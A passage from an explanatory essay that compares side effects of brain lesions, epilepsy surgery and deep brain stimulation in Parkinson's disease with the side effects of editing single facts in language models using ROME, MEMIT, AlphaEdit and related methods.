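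The team then destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. The experiment worked well enough in four of eleven birds to show changes over time. Activity in HVC dropped sharply, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. Resting activity recovered over the following hours, and song recovered by the second day. By the third day, the pattern of HVC activity during song differed from the original by no more than normal variation. The song returned in its old form with hardly any practice, so the birds had not needed to relearn it.

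Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC cells had adjusted to the missing input. Suppose a cell fires when its input reaches 1, and normally receives 0.8 from other HVC cells and 0.3 from Nif. Without Nif, its input is 0.8, so it doesn't fire and the sequence stops there. If its threshold then gradually drops to 0.7, that input is enough to make it fire again. A computer model of a chain of many such cells predicted that songs would at first slow down and break off early, as the birds' songs did.

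A deficit that appears when a region is silenced has at least two explanations. The region may be instructive, meaning it supplies information or computation the skill needs, or permissive, meaning it only keeps another region in a state where that region can function. Recovery after a lesion doesn't distinguish between these explanations either, because an alternative route may have replaced an instructive region.

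Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, found a way to tell these apart. They trained mice to detect faint visual patterns, then used light to silence the primary visual cortex on a third of trials, which worsened performance on those trials. When they then silenced the region throughout every session for six days, the mice largely recovered by the first full day. When they went back to silencing it on a third of trials, the deficit returned. If a downstream area had adapted and no longer needed its input from visual cortex, brief silencing should have become harmless. Any such adaptation probably did not wear off between sessions, because the mice did not start each day of continuous silencing badly. Visual cortex therefore seems to be the region that mice normally use for this task, even though they can manage without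 it.

The timing of a test also matters in these experiments. E.G. had temporary memory trouble, which Scoville and Milner attributed to pressure on the opposite side of the brain. If Milner had tested E.G. only in the first weeks after surgery, she might have concluded that losing the right hippocampus is enough to cause amnesia. Stavrogianni and colleagues excluded results from the first six months after surgery, which should remove many such temporary effects.

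### Functions that can be lost separately

Brain damage often leaves some abilities almost untouched, which is evidence that functions are at least partly separable. H.M., for example, had severe amnesia but reasoned normally. A single contrast like this can mislead if one task is harder than the other, because mild general damage might make a patient fail only the harder one. A difference in difficulty can't explain a double dissociation, in which one patient is impaired at the first task but not the second, and another patient shows the opposite pattern.

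Short-term and long-term memory are a classic case of double dissociation. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* describes patients with damage to the inner temporal lobes who recalled short sequences normally for up to 12 seconds but had poor long-term memory. In 1969 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described the reverse in patient K.F., who could repeat only one or two digits but learned normally over longer periods. Damage to the inner and outer parts of the temporal lobe also comes close to a double dissociation. Scoville and Milner report that their patients passed visual tests on which people with damage to the outer cortex do badly. They also discuss another surgeon's patient, who lost the outer cortex on both sides but kept much of the hippocampal region and had only temporary memory problems.

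Surgical results only partly support the textbook view that verbal memory depends on the left temporal lobe and visual memory on the right. In the 2025 meta-analysis, open surgery harmed verbal memory more often on the left than on the right, but visual memory declined in 16% of patients regardless of side. Some patients may remember drawings partly by describing them in words, which would make the visual tests a poor measure of what the right side does.

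Even a perfect double dissociation is compatible with reuse. Suppose that naming depends on regions A and C, and face recognition on B and C. Damage to A impairs only naming, and damage to B impairs only face recognition, but damage to C impairs both. The dissociation shows that each function depends on some tissue the other doesn't need, so it may be possible to remove one function without impairing the other. A surgeon still has to find out whether the tissue to be cut is more like A or more like C.

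### Testing before cutting

By keeping the patient awake during the operation, surgeons can test whether removing tissue would impair speech. The patient names pictures or speaks while the surgeon briefly applies a weak current to one spot on the cortex after another. If the current repeatedly interrupts speech at some spot, the surgeon tries to leave that spot in place. The test reversibly mimics the removal in the same patient, so it can account for differences between brains.

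The map covers only the abilities that someone tests. Most of the open-surgery patients in Drane and colleagues' comparison were treated at the University of Washington, where surgeons mapped speech before operating on the language-dominant side and used the results to decide how much to remove. Verbal memory still declined in nearly half of the language-dominant group. Memory can be mapped too. In earlier work that Drane and colleagues cite, stimulating part of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal lobe, disrupted verbal memory. But testing each extra ability adds time, and patients can stay awake and cooperative only for a limited period.

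The results from rats and songbirds suggest that mapping could also lead a surgeon to spare tissue the patient could do without. A brief current might interrupt speech by disturbing a distant region that would have adjusted within days if the tissue had been removed. In epilepsy surgery, the spared tissue might be producing seizures. Mapping one spot at a time can miss a degenerate function, as lesion studies can.

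Memory is at risk in this way because one working hippocampus is usually enough to support it. Scoville and Milner report that Milner and Wilder Penfield had studied more than 90 patients after removals from one temporal lobe, and found general memory loss in only two. They suspected that in both patients the hippocampus on the other side was already damaged, so the surgeon had unknowingly removed the only one that worked. Doctors can now check for this with the Wada test, in which they inject a sedative into the artery supplying one side of the brain and test what the patient can remember using the other. Drane's group used it before surgery in patients whose memory seemed to be at particular risk.

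## What else changes under deep brain stimulation?

Unlike tissue removal, deep brain stimulation is adjustable, so clinicians can change the settings and see which side effects go away. In Parkinson's disease, some side effects depend on where the current goes, while others probably come from the surgery to implant the electrodes.

### What the current reaches

The subthalamic nucleus is only a few millimetres across, but its parts belong to different circuits. The upper, outer part, which surgeons aim for, mainly serves movement. A neighbouring part further forward serves cognition, and the lowest part serves emotion.

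The electrode usually has four contacts along its length. A clinician chooses which contacts to use and how strong to make the pulses, and the current spreads into the tissue around them. Researchers use a computer model based on the patient's scans and settings to estimate the region affected, called the volume of tissue activated. A volume that covers the movement part of the nucleus can easily reach the other two parts, and it often extends outside the nucleus. Newer electrodes split some contacts into three segments so the clinician can direct the current towards one side.

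*A brain network for deep brain stimulation induced cognitive decline* (Reich, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) reports that stimulation improves movement symptoms by 40–60% and also improves quality of life, but that up to 15–20% of patients suffer cognitive decline. The rate of decline is uncertain. *Cognitive outcomes of deep brain stimulation depend on age and hippocampal connectivity* (Howard, Reich and colleagues, 2025) cites rates from 5% to 40% and notes that researchers don't agree on which test to use.

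### Verbal fluency

The most consistent cognitive side effect is a decline in verbal fluency. *Declining verbal fluency after DBS in Parkinson's disease* cites meta-analyses that put the decline at about half a standard deviation. Its own 94 patients, in the Netherlands, named 38.4 words beginning with given letters before surgery and 36.1 about six months after. That loss is smaller than the meta-analyses found, since half a standard deviation of the patients' scores before surgery was six words. *N-of-1 tissue activation modeling reveals regional subthalamic stimulation predicting verbal fluency decline* found a much larger loss, from 40.0 to 31.7, among 30 patients at the University of Michigan.

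In the Dutch sample, 24% of patients declined by more than measurement error would easily explain, and 12% improved. Those who declined had started with higher scores, averaging 44 words compared with 34 for those who improved. This may partly be regression to the mean, since people who happen to do unusually well on one test tend to do worse on the next. After surgery, patients switched less often between groups of related words, such as words that rhyme, but the groups were about as large as before.

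Parkinson's disease itself reduces verbal fluency, so some decline might have happened without surgery. Højlund, Petersen and colleagues (2016), in *Worsening of Verbal Fluency After Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, highlight two randomized trials that included patients treated only with medication. In both, fluency fell significantly more over six months in the patients with stimulators. Patients also tend to take less medication after surgery, but two meta-analyses found no relation between that reduction and the loss of fluency. The remaining possible causes are the electrode and the current.

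### Electrode or current?

Surgeons push the electrode through the frontal lobe to reach the nucleus. If this damages tissue that fluency depends on, the decline in fluency is a case of spread, and changing the stimulation settings can't reverse it. If the current causes the decline, better settings might help.

The best evidence for insertion damage comes from a trial that left the stimulator off for three months in a randomly chosen quarter of patients. Højlund and colleagues report that fluency had also worsened in these patients by the end of the three months, before any stimulation. The current may still add to the loss. *Is Deep Brain Stimulation Associated With Detrimental Effects on Cognitive Functions* reports that a trial with this design found a greater decline after one year in patients whose stimulation had started immediately. But the other patients had also received about nine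 months of stimulation by then, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

Switching the stimulator off for a short test is a weaker experiment, because an effect of stimulation could outlast the current. Atkinson-Clement, Leimbach and Jahanshahi (2019), in *Subthalamic Nucleus Stimulation Does Not Have Any Acute Effects on Verbal Fluency*, tested 31 patients with the stimulator on and off and found no difference in fluency. But some movement symptoms take hours to return after the stimulator is switched off, and researchers in several earlier studies waited only 10 to 30 minutes before testing. Højlund and colleagues recommend waiting at least 45 minutes and perhaps two hours.

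Fluency also falls when surgeons implant the electrode in the globus pallidus, another deep structure that they reach through the frontal lobe. Trotman, Jelley and Umla-Runge (2025), in *Comparative effects of deep brain stimulation in subthalamic nucleus and globus pallidus*, reviewed eight studies that compared the two targets, and none found a significant difference in fluency. This is consistent with damage from inserting the electrode, but the two structures also belong to connected circuits, so stimulating either might disturb the same function. *Deep brain stimulation effects on verbal fluency* (2021) found that the decline was related to the height of the active contact on the left in patients with subthalamic electrodes, but found no such relationship for any contact position in patients with pallidal electrodes. Insertion could explain the loss that both groups share, and the current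 could add to it in the subthalamic group.

A study cited by Højlund and colleagues found no relation between loss of fluency and how many passes surgeons made with the thin recording electrodes often used to probe the area first. This contradicts the insertion theory's prediction that more passes cause more damage and so worse fluency. The route may matter more than the number of passes. The Michigan researchers cite a finding that fluency fell further when the left electrode entered nearer the outer side of the superior frontal gyrus, a fold of the frontal lobe.

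Keulen, Beudel and colleagues (2026), in *Basal ganglia neurophysiological markers of non-motor symptoms in Parkinson's disease*, think that insertion is the main cause and that stimulation contributes little. But they say so in only one sentence of their discussion, and their review, which is about electrical activity recorded through the implanted electrodes, does not weigh the trials against each other. Some of the recordings they review make it more plausible that stimulation is responsible. In small studies, patients with stronger rhythms of certain frequencies in the nucleus produced more words. This correlation can't establish that the nucleus helps people find words, but if it does, stimulating it could interfere.

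The Michigan researchers looked for the part of the nucleus where stimulation does the harm. On the left side, modeled activation of the upper part of the nucleus was greater in patients whose letter fluency fell than in those whose fluency held steady or rose (20 implants against 7, p = 0.031). But the amount of activation there did not correlate significantly with the size of the decline. The researchers also tested many combinations of location and outcome, a few of which would probably look significant by chance. Earlier studies disagree about whether the harmful location is higher, lower, further forward or further back. If the upper part is responsible, the side effect will be hard to avoid, because surgeons want the current to go roughly there. Even a reliable link between location and decline would not rule out damage from inserting the electrode, because electrodes that end in different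 places have often taken different paths.

Changing the frequency of the pulses avoids this problem, because the electrode stays where it is. In a study that Højlund and colleagues describe, stimulation at 10 pulses per second gave better fluency but worse movement than the usual 130. In *Antero‐Lateral Subthalamic Nucleus Theta Stimulation Improves Verbal Fluency in Parkinson's Disease*, Schoenwald, Bahners and colleagues (2025) tested six pulses per second on the left side in a double-blind experiment with 20 patients. They directed the current in three directions, one at a time. With the best direction, patients produced significantly more words than with the stimulator off or with the current going in all directions at once.

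The researchers chose each patient's best direction using the same fluency scores, though. If direction made no difference and a patient's scores varied only by chance, the best of three would still be, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above that patient's mean. Schoenwald and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking inflates the effect. Undirected stimulation was not significantly better than none, and the cluster of helpful locations on their map was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). The researchers did not measure movement at these settings, so fluency may have improved at the expense of movement. Even if slow pulses improve fluency, fast ones may not be the cause of the decline after surgery.

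Insertion damage therefore probably explains much of the decline. The current can change fluency in some patients, but how much it contributes at ordinary settings is still unclear.

### Hasty choices

The current explains another side effect much better. The neuroscientist Michael Frank proposed that the subthalamic nucleus acts as a general brake, briefly holding back every response when two options seem almost equally good, which gives the person time to choose.

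*Hold your horses* (Frank, Samanta and colleagues, 2007) tested this with choices between options with different probabilities of reward. A choice between an 80% and a 70% chance of reward involves high conflict, while a choice with one clearly better option involves low conflict. According to *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, healthy older people, patients without implants, and patients with the stimulator off all took longer over the high-conflict choices. With the stimulator on, patients chose faster under high conflict than under low conflict. Damage from inserting the electrode can't explain this, because the electrode was in place whether the stimulator was on or off.

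Medication did not change this effect, but it had the side effect of making some patients less likely to learn from bad outcomes. CTV News reported that the first patient in the study saw something he wanted across the room and tried to dash over without his wheelchair, and Frank had to catch him.

Later evidence on whether stimulation makes people more impulsive is mixed. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (2020) reviewed four studies of decisions under conflict, with 65 patients in total, and only two found that it did. The effect also depends on the kind of impulsivity. *In Parkinson's disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation* (2024) tested 20 patients and found that stimulation and medication together made them worse at controlling their responses. Neither treatment affected how much evidence they gathered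 before deciding, or how they weighed immediate rewards against later ones. *Modeling impulsivity and risk aversion in the subthalamic nucleus* (2024) found that stimulating the right subthalamic nucleus made its 15 patients take fewer risks in a card game.

Impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, become less common after surgery, according to *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (2024). Parkinson's medication can cause these disorders, and patients take less of it after surgery, which may partly explain the drop. A clinician who looked only at gambling could conclude that stimulation makes patients less impulsive, but results from Frank's task suggest the opposite.

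If Frank's theory is right, this is reuse in Anderson's sense, because one low-level operation, holding back a response, helps both to control movement and to make difficult decisions. It may then be impossible to find an electrode contact that affects one and spares the other, unless separate groups of cells do the two jobs.

### Mood

Stimulation has mixed effects on mood. Keulen and colleagues note that depression has improved and apathy has worsened after surgery, though changes in medication may explain some of this. The current is more clearly responsible for hypomania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. Several studies have reported hypomania when clinicians used contacts low on the electrode, in the part of the nucleus involved in emotion.

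Electrical recordings could help surgeons locate that part. In a study of 64 patients, 22 had contacts that induced hypomania. The theta rhythm (four to seven cycles per second) was stronger on sides of the brain with such a contact than on sides without one. When the contact was lower in the brain, the point where the theta rhythm peaked tended to be lower too. But this was the only study of hypomania among the 21 in the review. Half of the 21 studies had 12 or fewer patients with the relevant assessments, and Keulen and colleagues rated seven as having a high risk of bias.

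Hypomania seems easier to prevent than hasty choices without losing the benefit of stimulation, because moving the current upwards shifts it away from the emotional part of the stimulated region and towards the movement part.

### Relieving cognitive decline without losing the benefit

The strongest evidence that a cognitive side effect can be separated from the benefit comes from ten patients whom Reich and colleagues studied. All ten had cognitive decline after surgery, which showed up on a working-memory test. Patients heard a list of items and had to repeat the one that came a set number of places earlier. New stimulator settings improved their scores when the gap was two places. Their movement scores were practically the same with both sets of settings, at 30.0 and 30.5 points (p = 0.76). Each patient was tested with both sets, so the electrode, disease and surgical damage were the same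 in each comparison.

Reich and colleagues first asked whether the harmful settings had stimulated a different place. They compared the modelled fields point by point and found no location significantly linked to the decline, even without correcting for the number of points tested. The fields before and after the change overlapped heavily.

They then used brain scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to see what the stimulated tissue connects to, measuring how closely activity in each field rose and fell with activity elsewhere in the brain. They were particularly interested in the subiculum, next to the hippocampus, because earlier work had found that brain injuries that cause memory loss tend to be connected to it. The harmful settings were more strongly connected to the subiculum than the new ones (p = 0.015). In a search of the whole brain, they also identified the hippocampus, the caudate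 nucleus, the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the cerebellum that serve cognition.

The researchers calculated connectivity from location, without connectivity scans of the patients themselves. Connectivity still distinguished the settings when location did not, perhaps because the new settings moved patients' fields in different directions. If one patient's field moved upwards and another's backwards, the harmful fields would have no single point in common that the new ones avoid, but both changes could take the current away from tissue with strong connections to memory regions.

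The connections linked to cognitive decline also differed from those an earlier study had linked to movement benefit. The table shows how strongly each network's connectivity with the stimulated tissue correlated with the patients' results.

| Network | Correlation with working-memory results | Correlation with movement benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive decline | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Movement benefit | 0.08 | 0.60 |

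We would expect this pattern if benefit and harm depend on different connections. In the linear model, the two readouts would then point in different directions, so changing the settings could reduce one effect and keep the other. With only ten patients, though, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the cognitive network could be just as closely related to movement as to memory.

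Reich and colleagues used their results to make a map that gives each point in and around the nucleus a risk score for cognitive decline. Clinicians can use it to forecast decline from a patient's scans and stimulation settings, much as some researchers try to forecast the side effects of changing a language model. The risk was higher towards the bottom and front of the nucleus than towards the top and back. They tested the map on 33 other patients, who had taken a general cognitive test before surgery and again a year later. Patients with higher risk scores declined more (r = 0.39, p = 0.028). The third of patients with the highest scores lost an average of 4.5 points on the test, while the others lost about one.

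A correlation of 0.39 means the map accounts for about 15% of the variation in outcomes, and the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.05 and 0.65. Only six of the 33 patients had a clinically relevant decline. For 8 of the 11 patients at highest risk, the researchers found a different contact that should be safer, but they tried switching contacts in only one patient. Two weeks later, his cognitive score had risen from 11 points below its level before surgery to 6 points below, and his movement benefit was almost unchanged. He and his doctors knew about the change, and he had taken the test before, so expectation or practice could explain some of the improvement in his score.

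The original ten patients are also an unusual group, because Reich and colleagues chose people whose side effect had already improved under new settings without reducing the benefit. These cases show that the side effect can sometimes be separated from the benefit, but not how often. Reich and colleagues say the map still needs to be tested in a randomized, blinded trial.

In a follow-up, Howard and colleagues found the same overall relation in 28 more patients with Parkinson's disease, who rated their own cognitive impairment from 0 to 4. They also reanalysed data from the earlier 33 patients and added 46 people with Alzheimer's disease, who had received stimulation of the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus. A stronger connection to the subiculum was associated with worse cognitive outcomes among people under 65 (r = −0.31) but better outcomes among those over 65 (r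 = 0.36). This reversal, which shrinkage of the hippocampus with age seemed to explain, makes the map harder to use.

If this holds up, using the original map to reprogram a 70-year-old's stimulator could worsen the patient's cognition. It would also mean that side effects depend on the state of the tissue receiving the signal as well as on where the current enters. But the age groups were small, and patients were not randomly assigned to strong or weak connections.

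### Stimulation that responds to brain activity

Ordinary stimulators deliver the same current all day. Adaptive stimulators record activity through the implanted electrode and adjust the current in response. They usually track the beta rhythm, at roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second, which tends to be stronger when movement symptoms are worse. This is meant to give patients enough current when they need it and less at other times. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which adaptive stimulation used about 55% less energy than continuous stimulation, though all 19 studies in it had fewer than 15 patients.

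The largest trial so far, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), known as ADAPT-PD, evaluated 45 people who were already doing well on continuous stimulation. The patients knew which kind of stimulation they were receiving. Cleveland Clinic, one of the trial sites, reports that the trial met its main goal for time with good symptom control. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, patients had 60 side effects from stimulation while clinicians set up and adjusted the devices. Reprogramming resolved all but one, a case of insomnia. In the evaluation period that followed, 13 of the 45 patients had such side effects, none serious, according to Medtronic, which makes the device.

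These results provide little evidence about the side effects in this section. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* lists the trial's outcomes, which include movement, voice, sleep and quality of life but no test of verbal fluency, memory or decision-making. Patients who were already stable on continuous stimulation are also less likely to have had serious side effects to relieve.

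A device that follows the beta rhythm responds to movement symptoms, so it would reduce a cognitive side effect only if that side effect depends on the total amount of current, and it could not repair damage from inserting the electrode. Keulen and colleagues suggest following the theta and alpha rhythms instead, which are more closely associated with mood and cognition, and responding with slow pulses like those Schoenwald's team used. Present devices can't do this because they can't record and stimulate at the same frequency.

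## What else changes when one fact in a language model is edited?

Editing one fact in a language model, such as which city the Space Needle is in, also changes some other facts in the model, because they depend on the same weights. For the best-known editing method, a short formula gives the size of each change within the edited layer.

### Facts as keys and values

In each layer of a transformer, a weight matrix *W* combines the responses of the layer's neurons into the vector they add to the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat this matrix as a memory, in which the list of neuron responses is a key, *k*, and the output *Wk* is the value stored under it. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject, and the value carries information about it, such as its location in Seattle.

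Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), replaces one value. It needs the subject's key, *k*\*, which they average over several short texts that end with the subject's name. It also needs a new value, *v*\*, which they find by searching for a vector that makes the model produce the new answer. The edited matrix is

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*).

Here *C* = *KK*ᵀ, where the columns of *K* are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. ROME's update achieves this with the smallest possible total squared change in the outputs for the sampled keys. The update follows the least-damage formula from the linear model, applied to each row of *W* with keys in place of readouts.

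Subtracting *Wk* from *Ŵk* gives the change at any other key *k*:

change at *k* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) × (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*).

The first factor is the intended change, and the fraction is the share of that change that is also added to the other key's output. If *C* is the identity matrix and both keys have length 1, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. With a cosine of 0.3, the other key's output moves by 30% of the intended change.

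All these changes lie along one line, either towards the new answer or, if the fraction is negative, away from it. An edit that puts the Space Needle in Paris should therefore make the model slightly more likely to put similar things in Paris. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work with a related result. Adding text about an edit to an unrelated prompt could shift the edited model's answers towards the edit's target.

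The matrix *C* protects common keys at the expense of rare ones. Suppose keys have two entries and mostly point along the first, so that *C* has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let the edited key be (0.6, 0.8). If *C* were the identity, the edit would change the output for the common key (1, 0) by 60% as much as the output for the edited key. With this *C*, the figure is only about 10% for the common key, but 118% for the rare key (0, 1).

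*C* does not protect other facts about the same subject. These models compute the key at "Space Needle" without using any later text, so the key is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention the city or the architect. The fraction is 1, and both facts receive the whole change. Meng and colleagues try to limit the harm when they choose *v*\* by penalizing vectors that alter the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a".

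### Where to make the edit

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on a factual prompt, then again with random noise added to the subject's embeddings. They then repeated the noisy run while restoring one internal activation at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the model's original answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. They took this as evidence that middle layers store facts, so they edited there.

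Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) undermined this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They found that the layer where tracing locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit. This makes sense if an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. Any layer's matrix can add a vector to the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

Two small demonstrations on GPT-2 XL suggest the same thing. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, which presents a tool for inspecting edits, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. They also used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany. Before the edit, nothing related to South Africa appeared among the model's top ten candidates until layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" ranked first by layer 24, so the model seemed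 to process the new fact differently from the old one.

### When one edit wrecks the model

A few single edits do far more damage than overlap between facts would suggest. Yang and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, inserting the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. Afterwards the model could not produce coherent text and scored close to random guessing on three standard tasks.

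The usual tests of side effects can miss severe damage to a model. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. This raised the model's perplexity to 6,275 and left it with 55% accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of common sense about physical objects. Another edit changed the location of Vanderbilt University's headquarters from Nashville to Toronto, and the model still had a perplexity of 68 and an accuracy of 71%. But on locality, which measures whether an edit leaves unrelated knowledge unchanged, the first model scored 1 and the second scored 0. Yang and colleagues recommend monitoring perplexity instead.

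*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that the cause was an inconsistency in ROME's published code. The formula uses the same *k*\* throughout, which keeps the denominator positive, but the code mixed two versions of the key: the average over several texts, and the key for the subject with nothing in front of it. If the two versions differ enough, the denominator can be almost zero. In GPT-2 XL, it averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for edits that wrecked the model. If the numerator for an unrelated fact is 3, dividing by 9.60 gives a change 31% as large as the edit, while dividing by 0.04 gives one 75 times as large.

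In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits had a subject that was a single token at the very start of the prompt. The first token has no text before it, which may partly explain why its key differs so much from those of later tokens. Using the averaged key everywhere prevented the collapse. In GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity after any of these edits fell from about 26,000 to 71, compared with 69 before editing. But only 5% of the edits then worked, because the test prompts still began with the subject and so produced the key for a subject with no text before it. Putting random text in front of those prompts raised the success rate to 100%. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) independently identified the same inconsistency and released new code.

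Benz and colleagues tested this explanation in 2026 with three edits that earlier studies had not used. Two did no damage. One of these had a subject of several tokens at the start of the prompt ("Sri Lanka"), and the other had a single-token subject in the middle ("Germany"). The third edit, which changed China's continent to Antarctica, had a single-token subject at the start. Perplexity rose 50-fold, and the denominator was three orders of magnitude outside its normal range. The most dramatic side effect of editing one fact is therefore mostly a software fault, and it provides little evidence about how much facts share components.

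### Keeping edits away from other facts

A related method, MEMIT, edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. It does not require each new value to be exact. For one fact in one layer, its formula gives

change at *k* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) × (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (1 + *k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*).

If *k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\* is 9, the output for the edited key changes by 90% of the intended amount, and the output for every other key changes 10% less than it would under ROME.

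Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, put a stricter limit on the update. They take the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, find the directions that those keys do not use, and confine the edit to them with a projection matrix *P*. For a single edit this gives

change at *k* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) × (*k*\*ᵀ*Pk*) / (1 + *k*\*ᵀ*Pk*\*).

For a preserved key, *Pk* is zero, so the key's value does not change. In practice, the preserved keys have at least a small component in almost every direction, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused when the corresponding eigenvalue of *KK*ᵀ is below 0.01. The values for preserved facts can therefore still change slightly, and the method does not guarantee that facts outside the sample stay the same. If the edited key lies entirely in directions that the preserved keys use, *Pk*\* is zero and the edit does nothing, just as a clean push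 may be impossible in the linear model.

Fang and colleagues compared the methods after 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for the edited facts, and how often it still gave the correct answer the higher probability for similar subjects that the edits should not have affected.

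| Method | Llama 3 8B: new answer | Llama 3 8B: similar subjects | GPT-J: new answer | GPT-J: similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 8% | 89% | 16% | 83% |
| ROME | 64% | 49% | 58% | 52% |
| MEMIT | 66% | 52% | 99% | 64% |
| AlphaEdit | 99% | 68% | 100% | 75% |

Random guessing between the two answers would score 50% in every column, so ROME had done severe damage by this point. AlphaEdit is clearly better, but in Llama 3 its score still fell by 21 percentage points on subjects that the edits should not have affected.

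Part of the remaining interference may come from the keys. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, point out that a subject's key also contains features it shares with many other subjects, such as being a proper noun. Suppose two keys share a component of length 0.8 and each has its own component of length 0.6, with all three components at right angles. The cosine between the keys is then 0.8² = 0.64, even though their subject-specific components don't overlap. Park and colleagues remove the shared component before calculating the edit, and report that this preserves other facts much better than AlphaEdit alone.

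Fang and colleagues stopped at 3,000 edits, when Llama 3 still performed as well as before on six general language tasks. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed most of the original scores, then continued to 10,000 edits. After 5,000, all four models they tested preferred the new answers only about 49% of the time. GPT-J had returned to 98% by 10,000 edits, and they could not explain why. By then, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and the model was also worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. They suggest that the edits may have used up the free directions.

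Suresh and Hariharan's edited models also wrote incoherent text, even when the edits scored excellently. Replacing a faulty text-generation function fixed the unedited models' text but not the edited models', and the researchers could not determine whether the remaining incoherence came from another bug or from real damage. AlphaEdit largely failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, possibly because these models' layers are built differently.

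A stricter test is whether the model's answers to unrelated prompts stay exactly the same. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) found in *KLOD* that after 3,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit, only 16% of these answers stayed the same in Llama 3 8B, and almost none did in Qwen2.5-7B, where the edits themselves had also failed. Their method is a form of fine-tuning that stops raising the new answer's probability once it is high enough and penalizes changes to the probabilities of other words. It kept 45% of unrelated answers unchanged in Llama 3, but the new facts carried over to rephrased questions less often than with AlphaEdit (47% against 59%).

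### Wanted and unwanted ripples

Some changes to other facts are desirable. If an edit moves a footballer to a new club, the model should also change the player's league, but not the player's nationality. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured wanted and unwanted ripple effects in GPT-J on the RippleEdits benchmark. The wanted rate is the share of dependent facts that changed correctly. The unwanted rate is the share of independent facts that the model got right before the edit and wrong afterwards.

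| Method | Wanted ripples | Unwanted ripples |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60% | 66% |
| MEMIT | 58% | 66% |
| AlphaEdit | 67% | 71% |

AlphaEdit produced more ripples of both kinds. This is consistent with its advantage on similar subjects, because the independent facts here include other facts about the edited subject, such as nationality. Those facts share the edited key, so a projection that protects other keys can't protect them.

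The interference formula may also explain why wanted and unwanted ripples are hard to separate. A fact's share of the edit depends on how close its key is to the edited one, whether or not the fact should change. And since ROME pushes every fact along the same line, it can't give the player's league the different change it needs. Huang and colleagues found that unwanted ripples became more common as keys got closer. Wanted ripples were most common at moderate closeness, and very close keys could reduce them when the neighbouring facts needed different answers. These findings are correlations, because the researchers did not vary closeness experimentally.

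They then planned new values for the edited fact and its dependent facts together, and limited the size of changes whose keys were close to those of independent facts. With this method, GPT-J scored 66% and 60% on the benchmark's two measures of preservation, compared with 44% and 33% with AlphaEdit, but it still lost a third or more of what these measures cover. The wanted changes to dependent facts also improved. The share of successful edits fell slightly, from 99% to 96%, partly because the method skips edits whose planned values fail a check.

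Because real facts are messy, Nishi and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a small transformer on invented facts. The invented entities stood in a ring, and each fact gave one entity's position relative to another. The model's internal representations of the entities also formed a ring, which helped it infer facts it had not seen in training. Editing one fact distorted the whole ring and made the model worse at recalling and inferring facts about other entities. The distortion was greater when the new answer was further round the ring from the old one. This would follow from the interference formula if a more distant answer requires a larger change in the value, because the change for every other key grows in proportion. Nishi and colleagues found similar effects in pretrained language models.

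### Popular facts and distant errors

RippleEdits covers only facts that someone has already identified as related to the edit. To test a wider range, Zhang, Wang and colleagues built FACTPROP, a graph of 432,562 facts linking 100,015 entities (*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, 2026). Two facts are neighbours if they share an entity. The researchers taught four models, with 2 to 31 billion weights, false facts such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They then retested each model on facts up to five steps away that it had previously answered correctly.

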